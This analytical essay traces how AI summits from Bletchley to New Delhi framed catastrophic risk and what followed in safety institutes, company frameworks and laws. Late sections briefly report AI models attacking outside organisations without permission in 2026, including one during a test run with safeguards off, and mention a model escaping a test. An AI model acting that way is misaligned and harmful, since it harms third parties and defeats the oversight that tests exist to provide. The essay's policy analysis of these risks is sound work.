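Down To Earth's *AI Summit 2025* (2025) lists five themes for France's AI Action Summit of February 2025: public-interest AI, the future of work, culture and innovation, trust, and global AI governance. Safety became one subject within the theme of trust. At Bletchley, three of the four sessions on risk had dealt with misuse, sudden leaps in capability and loss of control.

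France also prepared differently from Britain, which had relied on a small team and a short series of events, most of them held after it had set the scope. France set up working groups that met between the summits. The governance group met for seven months and brought together 29 states, six international organisations, seven technology companies and ten civil society organisations, according to its co-chairs' *Statement on International Artificial Intelligence Governance*. The co-chairs, Indian official Abhishek Singh and French official Henri Verdier, wanted to find points of consensus and map the whole field of AI governance, from technical standards to public policy, with safety frameworks as one item. This was a sensible way to include many views, but mapping a field does not show ministers which problems to deal with first.

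The organisers also consulted the public. Make.org, a French consultation platform, ran the exercise with the university Sciences Po, the think tank The Future Society and other partners. More than 10,000 citizens and about 200 experts took part, far more than the British had reached in 2023. The governments' final statement does not mention the consultation, so any influence on the result is hard to trace.

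The AI Action Summit's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025) has six main priorities:

- wider access to AI, to reduce digital divides;
- AI that is open, inclusive, transparent, ethical, safe, secure and trustworthy;
- innovation without market concentration;
- a good influence on work and labour markets;
- sustainability for people and the planet;
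- closer international cooperation on governance.

Some practical measures came with these priorities. Nine countries, including France, India, Kenya and Germany, founded a platform to support AI projects in the public interest. The signatories welcomed an observatory on AI's energy use, run with the International Energy Agency, and recognised a need for a network of observatories to study AI's effects on jobs. They wrote that they had discussed energy "at a Summit for the first time", although it had been on the programme in Seoul.

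The signatories of the Paris statement said almost nothing about catastrophic risk. They commended the Bletchley and Seoul summits for their work on safety and noted the voluntary commitments made there. The word "risk" occurs only in their promise to keep addressing the risks of AI to "information integrity". They did not mention weapons, loss of human control or the thresholds that ministers in Seoul had hoped to propose by then. The Week's *88 countries, organisations adopt New Delhi Declaration* (2026) groups Paris with Bletchley and Seoul as summits that placed significant emphasis on frontier risks, but that description fits Bletchley and Seoul much better than Paris.

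The Brussels Times' *Paris Summit* (2025) reports that China signed the Paris statement but the United States and Britain refused. Press counts of signatories range from 58 to 64, partly because some include bodies such as the African Union Commission as well as countries. The published list also includes Hugging Face, the Partnership on AI and the European consumer organisation BEUC. Only governments and the European Union had signed the declaration at Bletchley.

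Britain and the United States refused for different reasons. HRD's *Over 60 signatories push for 'inclusive, open' approach to AI* quotes a British spokesperson who complained that the text lacked practical detail on global governance. The British government also wanted more on national security. Vice-President JD Vance told the summit that he had come to talk about AI's opportunities, not its safety, and warned against excessive regulation. A stronger passage on security might have satisfied Britain, but more regulation of frontier AI would hardly have won over the United States. The American government had changed three weeks before the summit, and no choice of themes by the host could have restored the position the United States had taken at Bletchley and Seoul.

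Some supporters of the earlier agenda were disappointed. Bengio said afterwards that the science showed major risks and that the summit had missed an opportunity to make leaders take them more seriously. Amodei of Anthropic also called it a missed opportunity and asked for more urgency at the next summit. Trade unions and campaigners had called Bletchley a missed opportunity in 2023, for almost the opposite reason.

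### New Delhi puts development first

India built its AI Impact Summit of February 2026 around three principles, People, Planet and Progress. Under these it set up seven working groups, which Carnegie Endowment for International Peace's *Global Technology Summit Innovation Dialogue 2025 Report* lists:

- economic growth and social good;
- democratisation of AI resources, such as data and computing power;
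- science;
- human capital;
- inclusion for social empowerment;
- resilience, innovation and efficiency;
- safe and trusted AI.

India chaired every group, alongside co-chairs from other countries. More than 100 countries engaged with the summit through these groups, according to the Indian government's Press Information Bureau (2026). By comparison, 27 foreign governments were invited to Bletchley.

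The consultation was under way by June 2025, eight months before the summit. The themes drew on more than 600 responses from citizens through a government website, consultations with over 500 organisations, and sessions in cities including Oslo, Tokyo, New York and Paris, according to AI Spectrum India's *India AI Impact Summit 2026 to focus on democratizing AI*. India therefore asked early enough for the answers to affect the themes, which Britain had not done. But 600 responses is very few for a country of more than 1.4 billion people, and the figures do not show whether anyone proposed a theme the government had not already planned.

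Balaraman Ravindran, who heads the AI school at the Indian Institute of Technology Madras, chaired the group on safe and trusted AI. The Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Japan lists Japan as a co-chair. The group met behind closed doors on 11 December 2025, with some participants online, after a day of public events that the Press Information Bureau (2025) announced. This meeting was the nearest equivalent to a Bletchley roundtable, but it took place two months before the summit and had a product to prepare, whereas the Bletchley roundtables produced only a list of discussion points.

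The group's work led to two main documents, a Guidance Note on AI Governance and a framework for a Trusted AI Commons. The Commons is a shared collection of technical resources, tools, benchmarks and good practices that any country can adapt. It could be useful to a government that has no safety institute and cannot afford to develop its own tests. Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing AI Assurance and Civil Society Engagement Following India's AI Impact Summit* accepts the need for such tools but argues that they are too narrow, because safety also depends on laws, institutions and politics. For example, a benchmark can show that a hospital's AI system makes errors, but somebody still needs the authority to make the hospital stop using it.

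The official list in IndiaAI's *Key Outcomes* also includes documents on child safety, climate and reskilling, as well as the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments. The commitments that companies signed at Seoul were called the Frontier AI Safety Commitments.

The governments similarly replaced "safe" with "secure" in their declaration, where the subject of the "Safe and Trusted AI" working group appears under the heading "Secure and Trusted AI". Britain had made the same change a year earlier, when it renamed its safety institute. The copy of the declaration from the Embassy of India, Belgrade does not contain the words "safe" or "safety". Its signatories recognised the importance of security, industry-led voluntary measures, technical solutions and "appropriate policy frameworks that enable innovation". They wrote that a better understanding of "potential security aspects" remains important,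 but did not identify any.

Every major AI power endorsed this text, including the United States, Britain and China. Russia and Iran did too, and the longer list from India's Ministry of External Affairs adds Colombia, Costa Rica and Guatemala. Governments can agree without leaving out danger, as the United States and China did at Bletchley when they accepted the phrase "serious, even catastrophic, harm". But by 2026 the American position had changed, and India was seeking many more endorsements than Britain had. Governments that endorsed the text agreed to "take note" of voluntary projects, which required almost nothing of them.

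### What the final texts contain

The table shows how often certain words appear in the main text of the documents, excluding headings and lists of signatories. The Seoul column covers all three texts from that summit, which together are about three times as long as either of the later texts.

| Subject | Words counted | Seoul | Paris | New Delhi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse | misuse, malicious, weapons | 6 | 0 | 0 |
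| Loss of control | human oversight, misalignment, deception, replication | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Present harms | privacy, bias, discrimination, disinformation, information integrity, inequalities, divides, market concentration | 4 | 6 | 0 |
| Benefits | benefit | 11 | 1 | 4 |
| Risk of any kind | risk | 27 | 1 | 0 |

A count like this is crude. The Paris statement contains many hopes for AI that do not use the word "benefit", and the New Delhi signatories acknowledged AI's growing demands on energy and natural resources, which none of the search words finds. Some people would not call a digital divide a harm that AI causes. The zeros for misuse and loss of control are more reliable, because reading the two later texts turns up no other wording for either threat.

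The counts also bear on whether attention to catastrophe had been crowding out present harms. If it had, present harms should have received more attention once governments stopped discussing catastrophe, but they gained only a little. Market concentration and the future of work were among the main priorities in Paris, but the Paris statement contains neither "bias" nor "discrimination", and the New Delhi declaration names hardly any harms. Campaigners had wanted less discussion of extinction and more of unfair dismissals, but both kinds of harm eventually lost space to access to AI, its adoption and economic growth.

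There is also a serious case for India's choice. For a country with few data centres and little money for AI research, lack of access to AI may be a more pressing problem than the misbehaviour of somebody else's model. But access is compatible with safety. A government that uses AI systems across its schools and hospitals has more reason to know how they fail, and to have tests that work in its own languages. The ministers in Seoul had combined access and safety by asking for testing methods that take account of cultural and linguistic diversity.

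### Geneva's two priorities

Switzerland will host the next summit on 21 and 22 June 2027. The Federal Council, the Swiss government, set the summit's direction on 12 August 2026 under the motto "Bridging Innovation and Trust". ICTjournal's *Le Conseil fédéral fixe le cap du Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) reports that the two priorities are the use of AI to drive innovation, well-being and social progress, and the conditions for developing and using it reliably and responsibly.

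Neither priority specifies a threat. Loss of control could fit under the second, and so could biased recruitment software or a chatbot that gives bad medical advice. The Swiss priorities are less specific than the British scope document of September 2023, but they were announced ten months before the summit. Britain's agenda narrowed considerably between the first announcement in June 2023 and the programme in October, so Geneva's could still narrow or broaden.

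The Federal Council appointed Fabiola Gianotti as its delegate. She is a physicist who directed CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, from 2016 to 2025. She will help to define the summit's themes, bring in senior participants from Switzerland and abroad, and encourage any initiatives that result from it. The environment, transport, energy and communications department leads the preparations with the foreign and economic departments. In 2023 Sunak chose a technology investor and a diplomat to prepare the Bletchley summit. Gianotti has run a scientific organisation that depends on many governments, and that experience may be useful if the Swiss want to bring scientific evidence back to the centre of the meeting.

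The government estimates that organising the summit will cost nearly 6 million Swiss francs. Sponsors may contribute, but their money must not influence the summit's strategic direction, official agenda or political results. This rule is worth having because sponsors are likely to be companies with an interest in the rules for AI, but it does not stop a company from seeking influence through a contact in the organising department. Critics of the Bletchley summit complained about private meetings with the prime minister, advisers' past employers and the choice of guests, none of which depended on sponsorship.

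Outside groups are trying to fill in the agenda. Partnership on AI announces in *Building Momentum from Delhi to Geneva* that it will prepare recommendations for the Swiss hosts and track progress on the promises from all four earlier summits. Such a record would make it harder for a new host to let an old promise disappear, as happened with the thresholds from Seoul.

Developments at the United Nations might also allow the summit to return to a narrower subject. The General Assembly has confirmed the 40 members of an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Global summit calls for secure, trustworthy, robust AI* (2026), and governments have agreed to hold a global dialogue on AI governance at the UN. Britain argued in 2023 that a summit should concentrate on what other forums do not cover. If the Swiss chose to use that argument in Geneva, it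 would be stronger than it was at Bletchley, because the UN dialogue would be open to all countries.

### The Paris Call of November 2026

On 9 November 2026, ahead of the Geneva summit, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. They promised to have AI systems tested externally "where appropriate" and to share alerts about serious incidents, The Next Web reports.

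France is an unexpected leader for this effort because its own summit had reduced safety to part of one theme. By late 2026, however, AI systems had attacked outside organisations without permission, and a state-sponsored group had used AI to do most of the work in an espionage campaign. Sharing alerts is a direct response to such events. If one developer's model escapes from a test, a quick warning could help other developers check their systems before the same thing happens again.

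A small group can agree on this sort of measure without persuading the nearly ninety countries that endorsed the New Delhi declaration. But the United States, China, Google and Meta, the participants this group most needs, did not sign. An alert system that excludes two of the largest AI developers will miss some incidents and fail to warn many of the people affected.

The promises are also weaker than the name suggests. The phrase "where appropriate" lets a company decide that outside testing is inappropriate for its own model. The signatories set no deadlines and no common limits on risk, whereas 27 countries at least planned to define such limits in the Seoul ministerial statement. A safety group complained that the Call lacks teeth. The leaders in Seoul had also listed monitoring safety incidents as a possible joint step, so the Call mostly revives ideas from two and a half years earlier,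 with fewer governments supporting them.

### Four ways to set the agenda

Shortly before the Paris summit, Velasco and colleagues compared four ways of setting the agenda and recommended changes to keep the summit series focused. Henry de Zoete, one of the main authors, had led Britain's preparations for Bletchley as the prime minister's AI adviser. He had helped put the most advanced AI at the centre of the agenda, so it is no surprise that they wanted to keep it there. Their comparison is still useful, and some of their predictions can now be checked against three later agendas.

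The host currently chooses each summit's topics and intended results. The advantage of this host-led agenda is that a government works hard for a summit it can call its own. Velasco and colleagues warned that topics might shift sharply from year to year and that a new host might neglect unfinished work, and both have happened. The thresholds are the clearest case, because ministers set themselves a target date and the next host's statement did not mention the subject. A host-led agenda is not necessarily biased against safety, since the same freedom allowed Britain to choose catastrophic risk in the first place, against the wishes of many critics, and would allow Switzerland to choose it again.

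Under the second option, several workstreams run side by side, each with its own participants and recommendations. According to the memo, this would bring in specialists and keep work going while the main theme changed, but it would require more coordination, and the groups might ignore one another. France and India both used versions of it. Workstreams kept safety on the agenda in New Delhi, where a group of specialists produced a guidance note at a summit devoted mainly to development. Safety got little weight in the final declaration, because its group was one of seven competing for space. The groups were also not very independent of the host, because India chaired all of them.

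The memo's third option, coordinated succession, would have three successive hosts write a shared 18-month agenda, within which each would choose its own priorities. The idea comes from the European Union, where three consecutive holders of the rotating presidency agree a common programme. Nobody has tried it fully at the AI summits, but two cases come close. Britain hosted Bletchley and then co-chaired Seoul, where severe risks kept a prominent place. India co-chaired Paris and then hosted New Delhi, where access and development became even more prominent. Overlapping hosts therefore seem to produce continuity in whatever those particular governments care about.

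The effect of such a plan on safety would depend heavily on which three countries made it. If Britain, South Korea and France had written one agenda in 2023, they might well have carried the thresholds from Seoul to Paris. France, India and Switzerland would probably have agreed on innovation and inclusion. Today the three would be India, the last host; Switzerland, the next host; and the United Arab Emirates, which will hold the 2028 summit. An 18-month plan would also no longer cover three meetings, because the first three summits fell within 15 months but 28 months separate Paris from Geneva.

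The fourth option is an international steering committee that sets priorities for the whole series. The memo says this would improve institutional memory and expertise, but warns that members might fail to agree or that civil society might get only token seats. It proposes combining the committee with the three-host plan and dividing each summit into two tracks. In the first, a core group of countries with advanced AI would discuss how to govern it, with the leading companies present. In the second, a wider group would discuss AI in the public interest, and the host would choose the topics.

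They named fifteen countries and the European Union as possible members of the core group. The signatures on later texts give a rough idea of how well such a group might have agreed. All sixteen had signed the Bletchley Declaration. All but China signed the ministerial statement in Seoul, which had specific passages on weapons and loss of control. All but Britain and the United States signed in Paris, and all sixteen endorsed the New Delhi declaration.

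If the committee had needed unanimity, China could have blocked the Seoul text, and the members would have had to settle for one as general as the Bletchley Declaration or as mild as the New Delhi one. A committee that decided by majority could have kept severe risks on the agenda after Seoul, but without the full support of the United States or China, where companies build most of the strongest models. Accepting a topic for discussion is a smaller step than signing a finished text, so the committee might have agreed on an agenda more easily than these figures suggest.

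The proposal also has a gap, because each host would keep the final say over what its summit produced even though the committee would set the agenda for advanced AI. Under those rules, France could have held every session the committee asked for, heard a full report on the thresholds, and still published its February 2025 statement.

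## What summit framing does to government attention

A summit's list of threats matters only if it changes what governments do. That usually takes several steps. Ministers talk about the threats, a government sets up and funds an office to deal with them, the office tests AI models for those dangers, and eventually a parliament requires companies to guard against them. The steps can come in a different order, and a government may take any of them for reasons unrelated to a summit.

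Speeches are the weakest evidence of government attention because they commit a government to less than offices, budgets or laws do. In 2019 Boris Johnson, then prime minister, asked the UN General Assembly whether AI would bring "pink-eyed terminators sent back from the future to cull the human race". Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman (2025) point out in *From Turing to Tomorrow*, their detailed history of British AI policy, that the speech did not immediately lead to any policy. Their account is not detached, since Anderljung also led the July 2023 paper that tied the term "frontier AI" to danger.

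### The British institute

In April 2023, two months before Sunak announced the summit, the British government announced £100 million for a Foundation Model Taskforce. According to Ritchie and colleagues, the Taskforce's job was to give Britain its own capabilities in AI and to encourage wide use of safe and reliable models. In June, the month of the summit announcement, the government turned the Taskforce towards safety and put Hogarth in charge. The alarm that led to the summit thus also redirected existing money, which ministers had set aside mainly for growth.

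The AI Safety Institute grew out of this Taskforce. In *UK Frontier AI Taskforce Update*, Donelan (2023) told a House of Lords committee that the prime minister had announced the institute on 26 October, before the Bletchley summit. The UK Government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*, published on the summit's second day, presents it as Britain's contribution to the testing that leaders and companies had agreed on that afternoon. The summit gave the government a deadline and an audience for the institute, but the delegates did not decide to create it.

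The change also removed the Taskforce's original purpose. Markson (2023), in *Government AI taskforce to become an institute*, reports that the institute kept the safety research, while the work on using AI in public services and building British capabilities stayed in the department. The UK Government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* defines the mission as minimising surprise "from rapid and unexpected advances in AI" and quotes the codebreaker I. J. Good, who thought it sometimes worthwhile to take science fiction seriously.

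The institute's first remit was wider than the summit's priorities, ranging from "social harms like bias and misinformation" to the most unlikely but extreme risks, according to Government Business' *UK launches AI Safety Institute*. The institute soon announced, in its third progress report, that it had begun testing advanced models for harmful capabilities before their release. But it relied on companies' cooperation, and Politico reported in April 2024 that many had not yet given it access to their best models before release. Jack Clark of Anthropic, which did give access, praised the institute for moving as fast as a technology start-up.

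The UK AI Safety Institute's remit narrowed in February 2025. Three days after the Paris summit ended, Peter Kyle, the technology secretary in the new Labour government, announced at the Munich Security Conference that it would become the AI Security Institute. In a letter to a parliamentary committee, Kyle (2025) wrote that the new name reflected a focus on risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The government also said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech.

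Ministers and critics disagreed about how much had changed. The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* quotes Kyle's assurance that the work "won't change", alongside criticism from Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute. Fortune (2025) reports that Hogarth insisted the focus had been on security from the start, which is hard to reconcile with the institute's 2023 remit. Bias was included in that remit at Bletchley and remained there for 15 months. Perhaps the institute had done so little on bias that dropping it made no practical difference, in which case including it had never mattered much.

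Kyle's examples still included biological weapons and cyberattacks, but not loss of control. He added fraud and child sexual abuse, which the government's 2023 security assessment had ranked among the most significant near-term risks. The institute's new stated remit was therefore closer to that assessment than to the summit's priorities. The institute still continued to study how models escape human control, and in October 2026 it published an investigation of the model that had attacked outsiders during one of its tests.

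The AI Security Institute says it was created to meet a need for technical expertise "in the heart of government". The UK Government's *AI Security Institute* page now lists it as part of the Cabinet Office, which supports the prime minister, rather than the science and technology department.

### The American institute and the international network

The United States announced its own AI Safety Institute during the Bletchley summit and placed it in the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency that works on measurement. The institute received $10 million in March 2024, far less than Britain's £100 million, although American companies build most of the strongest models.

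Dozens of companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google, urged Congress to keep the institute. But its name became a problem after Donald Trump won the 2024 election. Ritchie and colleagues quote Kara Frederick, a former Heritage Foundation expert who became an assistant to Trump, as saying that the term "AI safety" was "radioactive in some very conservative circles". In June 2025 the Department of Commerce renamed the body the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, complained that earlier officials had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation.

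The department still wanted the centre to study cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. As in Britain, the threats that fitted easily under "security" stayed on the agenda after the changes of government and name. Neither government included loss of control in its examples. It is harder to present as a security problem because it may not involve an enemy. In October 2026 the centre was renamed again, as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

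The evidence that the summits influenced other countries is stronger. Japan opened an AI safety institute in February 2024, three months after Bletchley. In Seoul, the leaders of ten countries and the European Union agreed to form an international network of these institutes. South Korea and Canada founded theirs in November 2024, and Australia announced one in November 2025, nine months after the Paris signatories had left catastrophic risk out of their statement. These governments copied a recent British model after promising one another to cooperate, and without the summits, so many would probably not have chosen the same kind of office within two years.

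Most of the new institutes are small. Canada set aside 50 million Canadian dollars over five years, Australia 29.9 million Australian dollars over four, and the Japanese institute has employed about 23 people. In December 2025, the institutes' network dropped the word "safety" from its name and became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as its coordinator.

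### What companies promised in Seoul

Companies that signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in May 2024 promised to assess their models' risks throughout development and to publish a framework for managing those risks. Each company would set thresholds at which a severe risk became intolerable and explain how it would stay below them. If it could not stay below them, it would not develop or release the model. As written, these commitments go further than anything governments signed at Bletchley, because they include a condition for stopping.

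The commitments do not list severe risks, so each company chooses which ones to measure, with advice from its home government where appropriate. Each company also decides what level of risk is too high.

The idea of safety frameworks came from the companies. *Measurement challenges in AI catastrophic risk governance and safety frameworks* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) notes that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had already published such frameworks before the Seoul summit recommended them. Anthropic published its first version in September 2023, six days before the British scope document appeared. Anthropic's framework named misuse, including weapons and cyberattacks, and the risk that AI systems act autonomously. The British government had asked companies to publish safety policies before the Bletchley summit, so even these early frameworks were not entirely independent of it.

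Stelling and colleagues count twelve companies that have published frameworks. Three did so before the Seoul summit, so the summit could have influenced the other nine. The dates suggest that it did, even though France had largely dropped the subject from the agenda of the Paris summit. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon all published their frameworks in the first ten days of February 2025, just as the Paris summit was about to open, which was the deadline set in Seoul.

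Six signatories had not published a framework: 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. IBM and Samsung also signed but are in neither group. The Chinese developers Alibaba and DeepSeek did not sign. Compliance was therefore good among the large American companies and poor among the Chinese ones. Mistral's failure to publish is awkward for France, which is the company's home and hosted the summit where the frameworks were due.

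Publishing a framework is only the first part of what the companies promised. Stelling and colleagues scored each framework against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34 percent and Cohere lowest at 8 percent, with a median of 18 percent. A company that matched the best framework on every criterion would score 54 percent. The scores measure only what companies wrote down, so a careful company with a short document can score badly. The team disclosed that its organisation, SaferAI, had helped third-placed G42 write its framework.

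Companies did worst on what mattered most in Seoul, stating how much risk they would accept. None scored above 25 percent on this, and most used phrases such as "may consider" to keep discretion over whether to pause. The developer xAI put measurable thresholds in a draft but removed them from the final version in August 2025. A month earlier, it had released Grok 4, which exceeded the draft's thresholds on tests of hacking ability.

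Nine of the twelve companies monitor between two and four kinds of risk, chosen from weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. Most do not explain why they left others out. OpenAI and Meta say they include a risk only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, "net new" and either sudden or impossible to remedy. Bias would fail several of these criteria, however much harm it does, because it is an old problem and usually does its damage gradually. Cohere rejects the risk that AI systems might replicate themselves and act autonomously because it considers the research immature. So the companies' lists resemble the one from Bletchley, but not every company accepted all of it.

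The definition of catastrophe also narrows the list. Anthropic's 2023 policy covered large-scale devastation "directly caused" by an AI model, such as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Kasirzadeh objects that this leaves out indirect routes to catastrophe, such as an arms race between states or several models that are each safe alone but dangerous together. She also finds no rigorous justification for the numbers. A company can put the same model in a lower risk category by raising the number of deaths in its definition.

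### Whether laws name the same threats

Two jurisdictions have since written such frameworks into law. The European Union's AI Act sets duties for developers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risk, meaning risk on a scale that could affect the whole European market or society. Developers can show compliance by signing a Code of Practice, published in July 2025, and supplying a framework to the EU's AI Office. The Office can fine companies up to 3 percent of their worldwide turnover for breaking the Act. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, requires large developers to publish a framework. A company can be fined up to $1 million each time it violates its own framework, although Stelling and colleagues note that it is unclear what would count as a violation.

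The table compares the threats that each text singles out. The row for the October 2023 US executive order covers only the order's definition of potentially dangerous models.

| Text | Weapons | Cyberattacks | Loss of control | Also named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's policy, September 2023 | Yes | Yes | Yes | – |
| British scope document, September 2023 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Interference with critical systems |
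| US executive order, October 2023 | Yes | Yes | Yes | – |
| EU Code of Practice, July 2025 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Harmful manipulation |
| California's SB 53, September 2025 | Yes | Only without meaningful human oversight | Yes | Serious crimes by AI without such oversight |

The match is close, with important exceptions. The European drafters added harmful manipulation, which overlaps with the disinformation that Britain had referred to other forums. The Californian legislators covered cyberattacks only when the AI system acts without meaningful human oversight. The main worry at Bletchley was an unskilled person using AI to attack a hospital. If that person closely directs the attack, it falls outside the Californian definition of catastrophic risk.

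California also sets a much lower threshold for catastrophe than Anthropic did in 2023. Under California's law, a single incident qualifies if it kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. If someone used expert help from an AI model to release a chemical weapon and killed 200 people, the attack would be a catastrophe under the law but probably not under Anthropic's 2023 policy.

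The EU AI Act shares wording with the Bletchley Declaration, which is stronger evidence of influence than a similar list of risks. In Recital 110, lawmakers write that "international approaches" have identified risks from "potential intentional misuse or unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". The declaration describes these risks in exactly the same words. EU negotiators agreed on the Act in December 2023, about five weeks after the Bletchley summit.

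The recital's more detailed list, which includes weapons, offensive cyber capabilities, models that copy themselves, harmful bias and disinformation, closely follows the code of conduct that the G7 published two days before Bletchley. So the summit supplied one general phrase, while most of the detail came from the G7, the forum to which Britain had referred misinformation. The European Parliament had already added rules on general-purpose systems to its version of the law in June 2023, so the summit did not persuade Europe to regulate these models.

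Some experts worked on both the summits and the European Code. Bengio, who leads the summits' scientific report, and Schaake, who chaired the Bletchley roundtable on society, each chaired a working group that drafted the Code. Anderljung was a vice-chair. A small group of experts can bring the same list of risks from one forum to the next without any government deciding to copy it. The summits' influence is therefore hard to separate from that of the experts, who would probably have held the same views if Britain had never hosted a summit.

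The California law has no comparable trace of Bletchley. In its opening findings, legislators refer to a working group convened by the governor and to developers' voluntary frameworks. The Seoul commitments helped to spread those frameworks, so the summits may have contributed indirectly. The timing gives little support for a more direct effect. Governor Newsom vetoed an earlier bill on catastrophic risk in September 2024, four months after the Seoul summit featured the subject prominently. He signed SB 53 a year later, seven months after the Paris summit had all but dropped the subject.

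### What the order of events can prove

President Biden signed the American executive order two days before the Bletchley summit, so its list of threats cannot have come from the roundtables. In July, leading American companies had promised the White House that they would test whether their models could help with weapons, hack or copy themselves. People in London and Washington were discussing the same threats months before the delegates met.

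A summit can influence governments before it takes place. Britain announced the dates of the Bletchley summit in August, and a government that wants to arrive with an achievement has a reason to finish its work in time. Gill, in *Rishi Sunak's AI summit gamble paid off*, mentions a debate about whether the Americans had upstaged their hosts by announcing their own safety institute that week. If the White House also hurried its executive order on AI because of the summit, then Bletchley influenced the date of the order more than its content. Such a gain can easily disappear, as it did when Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office.

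The change in British policy is also hard to attribute to the summit. Cheung, who analyses the role of ideas in policymaking, traces it to a sense of crisis that followed the release of generative AI models in late 2022 and early 2023. In this account the crisis came before the summit, so Bletchley looks more like a result of the new framing than its origin. Cheung also describes the power to set the agenda on digital technology as becoming a distinct form of power. This kind of analysis can show that policies changed as officials adopted a new way of describing a problem, but not what officials would have done without that description.

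### Who leads and who follows

If politicians follow public concern, a summit might influence them by getting a threat into the news. *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers* (Schiff, 2024) tested part of this idea for the United States. The study collected about 4.9 million public messages about AI on Twitter from 2017 to 2019, 1,477 messages by members of Congress, and articles from *The New York Times*. It sorted them by whether they presented AI as a matter of innovation, ethics or competition with other countries, and compared how attention rose and fell from week to week.

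In a week when public messages about AI rose by one standard deviation, members of Congress posted about 1.5 more messages than their usual 6.7, a 22 percent increase. When congressional messages rose, public messages increased by only about 2 percent, so the public seems to lead Congress. When Schiff looked at each frame separately, he found a clear relationship only for innovation, where congressional messages rose by 20 percent (p = 0.015). The estimate for ethics was 13 percent, but it could easily be due to chance (p = 0.149).

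The result for ethics is weak evidence that the public has no influence, because Congress posted only about two messages about it a week and people who post about AI on Twitter are not typical of the public. The result is still interesting because ethics rose from almost nothing to about half of all congressional messages on AI over the three years. Members of Congress may have become interested through researchers, campaigners or one another.

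Schiff warns against a causal reading, since an outside event could draw both groups' attention in the same week. His method can show whose attention on Twitter tends to rise first, but it doesn't measure changes in budgets or laws. The data also end four years before Bletchley, and none of his three frames is catastrophic risk.

In *Setting the AI Agenda*, Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2024) asked who had led the AI debate in Sweden. They found 318 opinion pieces in leading newspapers that mentioned AI between 2000 and October 2023, of which 74 were actually about AI. Three researchers read these and recorded whether risk was part of the main argument. They found that 31 were about concrete, short-term risks, 11 were about hypothetical or existential risks, and 32 did not argue about risk.

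Academics wrote or co-wrote 10 of the 11 pieces on long-term risk, and one mathematician was responsible for four of them. Politicians and computer scientists wrote none. The computer scientists wrote about short-term risks or did not mention risk. In a country the size of Sweden, a handful of people can keep extinction in the newspapers for months without any politician writing about it.

Moa Johansson, a member of the team, had co-written two of the articles, including one arguing that scare stories about AI hide the real problems, but another researcher classified both. A larger limitation is that counting authors does not measure whom ministers listen to. The collection also stops on 25 October 2023, a week before the Bletchley summit. Sweden did not attend, so extending the study by two years and comparing Sweden with a country that did would be a good test of whether summits change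 a national debate.

### Capabilities and incidents as the rival explanation

Perhaps governments pay attention to catastrophic risk when AI improves suddenly or does something alarming, and summits follow from that attention. Gill came close to this view a week after the Bletchley summit, writing that the forces behind AI's development were "technical and commercial, not political" and that governments were still catching up.

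British history supports this up to a point. In 2018 a House of Lords committee suggested that London host a global summit on the ethical use of AI by the end of 2019. Johnson gave his speech about terminators in 2019, but no summit took place. The main change by 2023 was ChatGPT, which gave millions of people their first direct experience of an advanced model. This new capability made the existing fear and the earlier proposal for a summit urgent. The number of Swedish opinion pieces also rose sharply from January 2023.

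But AI capabilities only partly explain how much attention governments give to catastrophic risk. AI systems improved greatly during 2025, the year of the largely automated espionage campaign, yet attention to catastrophic risk at the summits fell and the American government became less interested in regulating it. If capabilities alone determined attention, it would have risen. Kingdon's account of agenda setting fits this better, because it holds that a worsening problem also needs favourable politics to reach the top of the agenda.

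### Autumn 2026

Catastrophic risk returned to high-level politics between summits, in the second half of 2026, after the July incidents in which AI models attacked outside organisations. The most recent summit, in New Delhi, had produced a declaration that did not mention risk, and the next was still months away. On 28 July, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies asked the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately slowing automated AI development.

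*AI leaders beg* (Axios, 2026) reports that Amodei called for a slowdown in September, and that Altman, Hassabis and Elon Musk supported him. Amodei, Altman and Hassabis were also the three company heads who discussed existential threats with Sunak in May 2023, so the same people were prominent both times the subject rose up the political agenda. But their warnings are not enough by themselves. Amodei asked for more urgency after the Paris summit in February 2025, with little visible effect.

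Trump's reaction changed within weeks. On 14 September he called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax", according to the Associated Press. On 4 October he announced a task force called the Super Intelligence Force, led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence (Washington Examiner, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force'*, 2026). By early November Trump did not mind "guardrails", as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China. But on 19 November he told foreign leaders that the United States opposed "any form of robust regulation", Bloomberg reports.

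According to Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026), UN Secretary-General António Guterres urged countries on 23 November to agree within a year on a global framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight. The Geneva summit falls within that year, but he addressed his appeal to all countries, not just the summit's invitees.

These events count against the idea that summits are needed to bring catastrophic risk to leaders' attention. Incidents and pressure from inside the companies fit the timing much better. The incidents may not be the whole cause, since the companies also had stronger, unreleased models. Axios reported in late November that many Anthropic and OpenAI employees doubted that those models could be released safely.

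The earlier summits could still have affected what governments and companies could do once the subject returned. The British institute, which grew out of the preparations for Bletchley, ran one of the tests in which a model attacked outsiders, and then published an investigation. A state body with access to the models can give ministers evidence that does not come only from the developers. It can also create risks. The institute ran that test with internet access on and safeguards against cyberattacks off.

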